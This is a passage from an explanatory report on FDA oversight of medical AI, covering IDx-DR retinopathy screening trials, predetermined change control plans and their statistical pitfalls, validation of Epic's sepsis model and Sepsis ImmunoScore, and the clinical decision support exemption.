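Sensitivity and specificity can change too. Software usually finds advanced disease more easily than borderline disease, so sensitivity may fall where most cases are borderline. Measured accuracy also depends on the grading criteria used as the reference. On images from Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one set of criteria and 68% under another, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. Before relying on the US figures, a new health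 system would have to check that it defines the disease in the same way and test the software on some of its own patients.

### New versions and new cameras

The FDA has cleared two later versions of IDx-DR, and it asked for more evidence when the change was more likely to affect the diagnosis. The version it cleared in June 2021 added on-screen instructions, a training mode and other interface changes. The company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, submitted software tests and a usability study but no new clinical data, according to Innolitics.

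The version the FDA cleared in June 2022 had a new algorithm for checking image quality. Digital Diagnostics ran it on stored images from 850 patients in the 2017 trial. Sensitivity was 87.7%, compared with 87.4% for the original, and specificity was 90.1%, compared with 89.5%. The new version gave a diagnosis to slightly fewer patients, 95.2% instead of 96.4%.

Reusing the images saved the company from enrolling hundreds of new patients, but it could not fully test this change. In 2017, staff had retaken photographs when the old algorithm rejected them, so the stored images could not show which photographs staff would have retaken on the new algorithm's advice. Testing version after version on the same patients may also produce software that works better on those patients than on others.

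Digital Diagnostics developed a version for a handheld camera that takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a narrower view than the original camera. The change required another prospective trial with new patients, which *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes. The company ran the trial at eight primary-care sites in 2023, again with advice from the FDA.

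Competitors have also used the category. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight authorizations from four companies through July 2026. The latest is iPredict-DR, which the FDA cleared with IDx-DR as its predicate. Its maker, iHealthScreen, still ran its own prospective trial with a different camera. Among 871 patients, sensitivity was 85.6% and specificity was 91.8%.

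### Results in clinics

The trial's 96% rate of usable results depended on retakes and eye drops. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the software without either on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, where only 63.4% got a diagnosis. The rate in the US trial was similar before retakes and eye drops, when the original software could analyze the first images of 62.7% of patients. The two groups of patients differed, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that much of the software's success in the trial came from the imaging procedure.

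The photographer's practice also affected how many exams the software could analyze. On a medical student's first day of taking photographs, it could not analyze 46.9% of the exams. That fell to zero by the fourth day, but rose to 18.8% after a 196-day break.

Among patients with usable images, IDx-DR detected 94.4% of severe cases. It reported at least mild retinopathy in 30.5% of the patients in whom an eye doctor found none. That figure can't be compared with the US false alarm rate, because the US version counts mild retinopathy as a negative result. Hunfeld and colleagues also relied on a single eye doctor's examination of each patient, a weaker reference than the Wisconsin readers' assessments.

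Other research suggests better accuracy for this type of software in general. *From validation to public health impact* reports a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89% across 34 real-world studies. But these figures exclude images too poor to grade, which were the main problem in the German hospital.

The best evidence of a benefit concerns access to screening. In the randomized ACCESS trial, an autonomous AI exam raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Screening protects sight only if patients who need treatment then get it. IDx-DR is authorized in the US only for adults.

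No eye doctor reads the images, so someone else has to take responsibility for mistakes. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional.

### Why the FDA could certify IDx-DR

IDx-DR performs a single task, and the FDA could test it thoroughly because the conditions for that task were fixed. The images come from one model of camera, so the trial could use the same equipment that customers would use later. The software has only three possible results, and each leads to a definite next step. Specialists had also agreed on a severity scale long before the trial, so the readers in Wisconsin could judge whether each result was correct.

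A general AI system, such as a chatbot that advises clinicians, lacks IDx-DR's single question, fixed input and short list of results. Its users can ask about any disease in any words and may leave out important facts. Its answer may contain a correct diagnosis, a wrong dose and a sensible warning, so a tester cannot mark the whole answer right or wrong.

Some clinical AI tasks have an agreed right answer. Experts can determine whether a patient has retinopathy, regardless of whether a doctor or an AI system makes the diagnosis. But they may reasonably disagree about whether a frail patient should have surgery.

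Testing every task to the same standard would also take a very large number of patients. IDx's trial design called for at least 149 patients with retinopathy and 682 without it. At the same rate, a system that could diagnose 100 diseases would need almost 15,000 diagnosed cases, and its makers would struggle to find enough patients with the rare diseases. The FDA could still put a general model through a trial like IDx-DR's if the maker restricted it to one question and a few possible results, but the certificate would cover only that use.

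## Predetermined change control plans: approving updates in advance

Digital Diagnostics went back to the FDA each time it wanted to sell a changed version of IDx-DR. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can spare a maker some of those submissions. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and the tests they will have to pass, and the FDA reviews this plan along with the device. If a listed change later passes its tests, the maker can release it without another submission.

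### When a change needs a new submission

The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The rule is broader for devices with premarket approval, whose makers must file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. A maker that considers a change too small for a submission documents it internally, so the FDA depends on makers to recognize which changes need one.

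A retrained image model may look the same to a radiologist but give different answers for some patients. In November 2025 the FDA cleared a retrained version of BriefCase-Triage, Aidoc software that flags abdominal CT scans with signs of free gas, which can mean a perforated bowel. According to Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*, the new version differed from the old one mostly in the algorithm's training and performance. Aidoc still had to file a new 510(k), and it tested the software on 394 scans from six US sites. Sensitivity was 94.2% and specificity 94.6%, against a goal of 80% for each.

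According to the public summary of that clearance, the new version sends a notification in about 10 seconds, down from 264. The summary does not give the old version's accuracy, so a reader cannot tell whether retraining made the software better at finding free gas.

One such filing is manageable, but a company that often retrains dozens of algorithms would have to file constantly or hold improvements back.

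### From a discussion paper to a law

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed approving some changes in advance. A maker would file one document listing the changes it planned and another describing how it would make and test them. In February 2020 the agency authorized Caption Guidance together with a plan for later changes. The software helps nurses and other non-specialists take ultrasound images of the heart.

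Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans only afterwards (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). In December 2022 it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a maker make changes consistent with an authorized plan without a new 510(k) or supplement. The device must stay within its intended use, and a device with 510(k) clearance must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may also set performance requirements and require the maker to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

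The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The draft covered only machine learning, while the final version covers AI in general, according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025). The final version also has a new section on tracking versions.

The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025. According to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), the agency had removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December text had cited that administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from a 2023 executive order. The core of the policy stayed the same. The FDA's summary of the reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same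 three-part plan, available through the same three routes to market.

Other regulators are following. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national agencies, published principles for plans that cover medical software. Like US law, the principles require planned changes to stay within the product's original intended use. European law has its own rules on planned changes.

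### The three parts of a plan

The guidance is not binding, but it sets out what the FDA expects in a plan. The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The agency recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker should also say how often it expects to update the device, whether the updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every customer will get the same version.

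The changes the FDA considers suitable include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from other scanners, and adding a few inputs such as the patient's age. A maker may also plan to improve the device for a particular group of patients within the population the authorization already covers.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will carry out and check each change. It covers four subjects:

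- Data: where new cases will come from, how experts will establish the correct answers, and how the maker will keep test cases away from the developers.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining.
- Performance: the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all set in advance.
- Updates: how the maker will install the new version, inform users and monitor results.

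The test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version.

The third part is the impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the device will work less well for some groups of patients. The maker also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, since changes that are harmless individually may cause problems together.

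If a new version fails a test, the plan should commit the maker to recording the failure and not releasing the change. The one exception is that a maker that traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan may run the test again. This makes sense if, for example, a batch of image files was corrupted, but it also gives a company whose update failed a reason to look for such a cause. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing one test by luck, it has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests.

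A maker that releases a significant change outside its plan, or skips a step of the protocol, has probably broken the law. The FDA can seize the product or ask a court to stop its sale. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

### What a plan cannot cover

In its guidance the FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with invented products. The table gives four of them.

| Product | Change the maker can release under its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
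|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitoring software | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original | A claim to predict that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin lesion software for clinicians | Use on phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Flagging collapsed lungs as well |
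| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for one group of patients at particular hospitals | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |

In the feeding tube example, the maker finds that its new collapsed-lung function is as accurate as the one the FDA has already authorized. The maker still needs a new submission, because the FDA has not considered what happens when the software misses a collapsed lung. In the ventilator example, the plan lists the change, but the maker cannot follow the test method it promised.

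The FDA says that most changes to a device's indications for use (the condition and patients it is for) would be hard to judge in advance. It may allow some, such as naming an additional compatible device.

### How users learn about an update

The label should state that the device has an authorized plan and that an update may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker should revise the label to describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The label should leave out unreleased changes, because they would confuse users. The public summary of the authorization should describe the planned changes and their tests, although a maker may withhold trade secrets.

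The guidance also lists questions for makers to consider, including whether users can decline an update and whether the maker can return devices to the previous version. The FDA also asks whether the maker will rerun stored patient data through the new model and tell users if the results differ in a way that matters for care. The new version might give a different answer for a patient whom the old one judged healthy, and without a rerun neither the patient nor the doctor would find out.

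### An update to lung scan software

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update made under a predetermined change control plan. The updated product, IMVARIA's Fibresolve, analyzes chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs become scarred for no known reason. Doctors sometimes need a surgical biopsy to tell it from similar conditions. The FDA authorized Fibresolve and its plan through the De Novo route in 2024.

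Version 1 used only the CT scan. For version 2, IMVARIA added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out. The company trained this model on the same group of patients as version 1, so the new data were mostly additional details about those patients. If a clinic lacks these details, the software uses version 1.

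IMVARIA tested both versions on a locked set of 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The company had used the same set to test version 1 before authorization, and none of the patients had contributed to training.

Version 2 had to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to pass a non-inferiority test, which is used to show that a new version is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. IMVARIA's margin was 10 percentage points, so the data had to rule out a larger drop in either sensitivity or specificity.

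| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 | −0.5 to +3.7 |

Version 2 passed. It detected the disease in three more of the 83 patients who had it and gave three fewer false positives among the 217 who didn't. The intervals for both differences include zero, so chance could explain the improvement. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases.

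The test was also lenient. Version 1, the weaker version, would have passed as an update to version 2. Swapping the two reverses the sign of the differences, so the interval for sensitivity would have run from −9.1 to +1.2, still entirely above −10.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that the company based the margin on the lower confidence limit of version 1's results. Version 1's sensitivity was 41.0%, with a lower limit of 31.0%. This is a questionable way to set a margin, because a smaller original study would have had a wider interval and so allowed a larger loss. A 10-point loss from 41% would mean finding about a quarter fewer patients with the disease. How much loss patients can tolerate depends on what happens to those the software misses, not on the size of an earlier study.

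### How small losses add up

If a plan allows each version to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before it, a device that starts at 90% sensitivity could fall to 80% after five updates. Every update would meet the limit, but the device would now miss 200 of every 1,000 patients with the disease, up from 100. Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep", and it can happen when they compare each new drug only with the previous one.

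If each update only has to come within 2 percentage points of the version before it, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 88% and then to 86%. Comparing updates with the original version prevents this, because the second update would be 4 points below the original and would fail. But comparison with the original alone could allow a large drop after an improvement. If the first update raised sensitivity from 90% to 96%, the next could lower it to 88% and still pass, although clinics would lose 8 points. This is a good reason to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version, as the FDA recommends.

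Section 515C applies a similar principle to competitors. If another company's predicate is a device with a plan, the company must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized, not one later changed under the plan. But once the FDA clears the changed version in a new submission, that version can serve as a predicate. The baseline for comparison can therefore fall over a series of submissions, even if no single plan allows it to.

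A strict margin also requires many patients. When two versions read the same cases, only the cases on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on a share *d* of *n* patients with the disease and are about equally sensitive, the 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity extends roughly 1.96 × √(*d*/*n*) on either side. The Fibresolve results imply that the two versions disagreed on about 6% of the 83 patients with the disease, so the interval extends about 5 points each way. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 580 patients with the disease, seven times as many as IMVARIA had.

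Bad updates can also pass by chance. A test with a 5% error rate passes 1 in 20 versions that fall just short of the limit. If a maker tests 20 such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The maker releases the versions that pass, so over the years some that fall short can reach patients.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated long series of updates under different approval rules. Bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that did not limit errors over the whole series. The researchers also designed two rules that set one limit on mistakes for all the updates together, instead of allowing a new 5% chance of a mistake with every test. These rules controlled bio-creep and still let most useful updates through.

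*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such rules control errors only if the data keep coming from the same kind of patients and equipment. Hospitals often break that assumption, for example by buying new scanners or starting to admit sicker patients. The FDA asks makers to specify statistical tests for each planned change, but its guidance sets no limit on errors across a series of updates.

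### Why a test set wears out

A maker that reuses the same test cases can end up with scores that are too high, even if its developers never see the images, because they can still see the scores and keep the versions that do best.

Suppose a company tests ten candidate models on 100 patients with a disease, and each model's true sensitivity is 80%. Chance alone will typically move each score about 4 points up or down. If the models make unrelated mistakes, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average, so the company would report a sensitivity about 6 points higher than clinics would get. Similar models tend to fail on the same patients, which reduces this inflation but does not remove it.

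The danger was small for Fibresolve because version 2 was a single planned change and only the second authorized version tested on those 300 patients, but it would be greater for a tenth version. The patients had also entered research collections between 2005 and 2018, so their scans provide little evidence of how either version handles the newest equipment.

The FDA allows makers to use test data more than once, but asks those that plan to do so how they will keep developers from learning too much about the data and the results. An outside party could hold the cases and report only whether a version passed, much as a contractor kept IDx away from the results of its trial. A company can also replace some of the cases each year and still compare updates with the original device, by storing the original software and running it on the new cases too.

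### Local and automatic updates

A plan can allow different hospitals to have different versions. The maker must then explain which local conditions justify a change, such as a patient group that is more common at one site. Local retraining may help where a general model does poorly, but a single hospital often has too few cases for a good test. If a test includes 50 patients with the disease, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 98%. Monitoring also becomes harder, because a maker with 200 local versions has to work out which one a complaint is about.

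In August 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies petitioned the FDA about vision language models, which take in images and produce text, according to The FDA Group. Mosaic asked whether such a model is itself a device that needs authorization if the seller expects hospitals to fine-tune it on their own data. An ordinary change control plan describes changes that the maker will carry out and test, but here the hospital would be making the change.

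With automatic updates, the software changes itself as new data arrive. When the final guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were still "locked", meaning that their algorithms did not change in use. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes, and suggests that makers limit how far these changes can go and talk to the agency before they file. The testing problems described above would be worse for a device that updates every night, because it could use up a test set within weeks and its maker would have little time to review a poor result.

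### How many devices have plans

Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of these devices were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anesthesiology. The FDA did not publish its final guidance until December, so these companies mostly prepared their plans from the draft and conversations with the agency.

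One device in six is a modest share, given that a plan spares companies later submissions. But a plan makes the first submission longer and more complicated, and a company that rarely retrains its model gains little from it. If a plan is weak, the company can withdraw it and the FDA can still authorize the device.

### Who checks the result

Under a plan, the FDA examines the test and the pass mark in advance. The maker then runs the test and decides whether the new version has passed, and the agency does not have to see the result before that version reaches patients. Because of that earlier review, a plan differs from the manufacturers' monitoring that the FDA refused in April 2026 to accept in place of review before sale. When the maker next files a submission for the device, it should summarize the changes it has made, which the FDA says it does not intend to review again.

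The arrangement therefore relies on the company's quality system, its internal procedures for designing, testing and documenting changes. For a device that needs premarket approval, the FDA must reject the plan if it finds that the company's manufacturing methods or controls break the quality rules. For 510(k) clearance, which covers almost all AI devices, the FDA can reject the plan for such violations only if they are likely to create a serious risk to health.

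### Changes that nobody foresaw

The main objection to these plans is that a maker must know when it files what it will want to change. AI methods change quickly, and a company that filed in 2022 might have planned to retrain its model on more scans without foreseeing that a new type of model would soon do better. Its plan would then cover the less useful improvement.

A plan can still be flexible. In the FDA's skin lesion example, the plan covers any phone whose camera meets the standard, so the maker does not have to name future phones. A company can also file a revised plan. If the device itself has hardly changed, the FDA says it will focus on the revisions, and a Special 510(k), a type of submission for changes to a maker's own device, is sometimes enough. Companies can use the ordinary route for everything else, as Aidoc did for its retrained model.

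It is also reasonable to require a new review for changes that the plan did not describe, because the FDA can approve a change in advance only if it can judge the likely harms and the proposed test.

The objection is stronger for general AI systems. Fibresolve's update was easy to specify and test because the product answers a single question, but a company that replaces the language model behind a clinical chatbot may change its answers to thousands of questions, including many that no one has tested. The company will have even less control if an outside supplier makes the change. Even so, the FDA has authorized a plan for UpDoc, a product whose language model talks to patients. A plan for a clinical chatbot could require each new model to pass fixed tests on a list of clinical tasks before release, but it would protect patients only for those tasks, so the maker would also have to keep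 the chatbot from taking on others.

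## Sepsis alerts and the exemption for clinical decision support

The FDA can approve updates in advance only for products that it reviews, and it does not review much of the software that advises clinicians. For example, hundreds of US hospitals use a model without FDA review to predict which patients will develop sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model comes from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records. About one in three patients who die in a hospital has sepsis. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early, so a reliable warning could save lives.

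### What the Epic Sepsis Model did at Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model reads a patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

In 2021 Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. The test covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 people in 2018 and 2019, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the federal institute that supported the research. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. The model missed 1,709 of them (67%), though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalizations.

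University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis prediction tool, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Of the patients with an alert, 12% had sepsis. About 7% of all hospitalizations involved sepsis, so an alert gave doctors little information beyond the average risk.

Singh said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis could order antibiotics, the order could raise the score, and the model would be credited with predicting what the doctor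 already suspected.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much late scores affected the model's accuracy. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, 4.9% of them with sepsis, discarding more of the late scores each time.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
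| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance in the situation in the bottom row, where a warning would be most useful. Some of the drop may occur because records contain less information early in a hospital stay. But in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had started tests or treatment before the patient met the definition, so many of the model's apparent successes came too late to give them new information.

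### Epic's answer

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. The company told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms for ordinary doctors and nurses. It also said that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

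Michigan's choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. That threshold was also within the range Epic recommended, and the model, which missed 67% of cases, would have missed more at a higher one. The model's detection of sepsis in 183 patients whom doctors had overlooked is a better argument, since that is its purpose. But it raised alerts in about 6,900 hospitalizations, or roughly 38 for each of those patients.

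Other hospitals also had poor results with the first version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (University of Michigan) describes a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

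The best evidence in Epic's favor comes from a randomized study in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. MetroHealth reported that patients whose doctors could see the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital. The alerts also went to pharmacists, which may have helped. A model's usefulness depends on the hospital's response as well as the model's accuracy, so even a mediocre model can be useful if the hospital organizes a quick response to its alerts.

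### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The company switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis and to a more flexible type of model that each hospital can train on its own patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It performed better than the first version at every site. To compare sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

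| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three sites. Every site had trained the model on its own patients, so the four sites were in effect running different models under one name. A certificate based on Emory's results would have led Michigan's doctors to expect about twice as many correct alerts as they got.

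The last column shows patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores for these patients, so the researchers excluded them. If the model caught 60% of the other cases at Michigan, it gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The results also depend on whether researchers count each patient once or count every score. The model scores a typical Michigan patient 93 times, and using only the highest score ignores how often the model is wrong from hour to hour. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when every score counts. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within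 the next 12 hours. At five minutes per alert, these checks would take about two to three hours per case.

Their study did not test whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, three years after the new version came out, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

### What Sepsis ImmunoScore had to prove

Prenosis, a Chicago company, asked the FDA in May 2023 to authorize its sepsis software, Sepsis ImmunoScore, and received a De Novo grant 11 months later. MedTech Dive reported that the software was the first AI sepsis tool to get FDA authorization, although hospitals were already using others that were not authorized.

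ImmunoScore has a narrower use than Epic's model. A doctor who already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture can request a score. The software then uses up to 22 measurements to put the patient in one of four risk categories. It gives one result for each request and does not monitor patients continuously.

Prenosis tested the software on stored data from 746 patients at three hospitals. Three physicians reviewed each patient's record, without seeing the scores, to decide whether the patient had sepsis. The AUC was 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.86, against a goal of 0.75. Sepsis occurred in 3% of patients in the lowest risk category and 70% of those in the highest, according to the FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*.

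The test was less independent than it could have been. The summary describes the three hospitals as independent of the algorithm's training and tuning sites, but a table in the same document lists two of them as tuning sites. The physicians also worked at the hospitals whose patients they judged, although the FDA recommends outside reviewers. Prenosis ran an additional study to check for bias, and the FDA accepted its results. The test was standalone, like CureMetrix's study of cmTriage, so no doctor used the score to treat these patients.

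The order that created the new category lists over-reliance on the software as a risk to health (FDA, 2024). Makers must therefore show that the intended users can interpret the results correctly. They must also publish results for different groups of patients, monitor performance in real use and tell users how well the device currently performs. Epic's customers had to get much of this information from academic studies.

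FDA review has not eliminated false alarms. In April 2026 the agency cleared a sepsis product from Bayesian Health that monitors all adult patients continuously, with ImmunoScore as its predicate. The company aimed to show sensitivity above 80%, but the software found 185 of 233 sepsis cases (79.4%), with a 95% interval lower bound of 74.2%. Only 11.7% of its flags were correct. The FDA clearance file reports the missed target and relies on the "totality" of the device's performance. Still, hospitals can read about the missed target before buying the product.

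### The four criteria

The exemption that Congress created in 2016 is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software must meet all four of its criteria, which the law firm Covington sets out in a client briefing. In plain words:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
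2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

Software that analyzes a mammogram or a CT scan fails the first criterion, even if it explains its answer well. This is the main reason the FDA reviews imaging AI while much text-based advice goes unreviewed. A model that reads a doctor's notes and suggests a treatment can qualify for the exemption, but a chatbot for patients can't, because the third criterion covers only software for professionals.

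The first criterion sorts software by its input, which is a poor guide to risk. A radiologist can look at the spot a program marked on a scan and judge whether it is a tumor, but a doctor has no comparable way to check a sepsis score built from dozens of measurements. If software that is harder to check needs more scrutiny, some exempt software deserves more than some imaging products.

### How the FDA changed its reading

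The FDA explains in guidance how it applies the criteria. It published a strict version in 2022 and a looser one on January 6, 2026, which it replaced on January 29 with a reissued *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the 2022 guidance with the January 6 version.

| Software feature | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
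|---|---|---|
| Gives one recommendation instead of several | Device | Enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Gives a risk score for a specific disease | Device | Enforcement discretion for some scores |
| Supports an urgent decision | Device | Device |
| Explains its method to the clinician | Detailed disclosure | A summary suited to the user may be enough |

Enforcement discretion means that the FDA could regulate a product but chooses not to. The agency did not decide that software with a single recommendation meets the third criterion, so it can reverse this policy without a change in the law. The other criteria still apply.

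The guidance doesn't explain how a maker should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. That matters because a model may offer a single treatment when it has failed to identify others. A doctor who sees a list can at least compare the options on it.

Sepsis alerts probably remain devices under both versions. In one example, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion over software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts, but requires review if the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert is much closer to the second case. The difference between Epic and Prenosis is therefore due at least as much to who applied and what the FDA chose to enforce as to the text of the law.

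Epic could argue that the guidance goes further than the statute, as the law firm King & Spalding argued about the 2022 version in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*. The statute's third criterion requires only that software support or provide recommendations. It doesn't mention risk scores, urgency or the number of options.

Neither version discusses AI specifically, although FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the 2026 revision as a way to promote AI innovation. Makers of chatbots for clinicians have to infer from examples about other software whether they need authorization.

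### One model, two uses

Suppose a radiologist writes that a CT scan shows a solid 7-millimeter nodule in the right lung. A language model summarizes the findings and recommends another scan in 6 to 12 months, in line with a clinical guideline. The FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support includes a similar example. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the FDA will not enforce device requirements if the model works from the radiologist's findings, bases its recommendation on accepted guidelines and leaves a professional to finalize the report.

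If the hospital gives the same model the scan itself and asks for the same summary, the model fails the first criterion because it analyzes a medical image, even if it produces the same words. Its maker needs FDA authorization for that use. The law exempts individual software functions, so one product can contain both reviewed and unreviewed functions.

The distinction makes sense in this case. If the model writes "left lung" in the first use, the radiologist can compare the summary with their own findings. If it overlooks the nodule in the second, the radiologist can't tell from the summary and has to find the nodule on the scan.

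The distinction is harder to defend if a different AI system wrote the findings. The language model would still receive only text, but no radiologist would have confirmed that the text was true. The FDA's example does not cover this case, because it starts with a radiologist's own findings.

### Can clinicians check the advice?

The case for the exemption is strongest for software that works like a reference book. If a program warns that a drug is unsafe for patients with kidney disease and cites the guideline, a doctor can look up the guideline and the patient's kidney tests in a minute. FDA review would add cost and delay but little safety. Makers of exempt software can also improve it quickly. Epic, for example, replaced its sepsis model with a better one without waiting for the agency.

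But the same freedom let hospitals keep using the old model for years after researchers had shown its weaknesses. The model had already been on the market for about three years when the Michigan study appeared.

The fourth criterion assumes that clinicians have time to review a recommendation, but with sepsis they often don't. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Carefully checking every alert may delay treatment for the next patient, but doctors who stop checking will either ignore the alerts or follow them. The FDA recognizes the problem and treats software for urgent decisions as a device, but it has not said which decisions count as urgent.

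Complex models are also hard to check. ImmunoScore combines 1,000 decision trees and shows which measurements raised or lowered a patient's score. A doctor can confirm that the blood pressure on the screen is right, but not that the model gave it the right weight.

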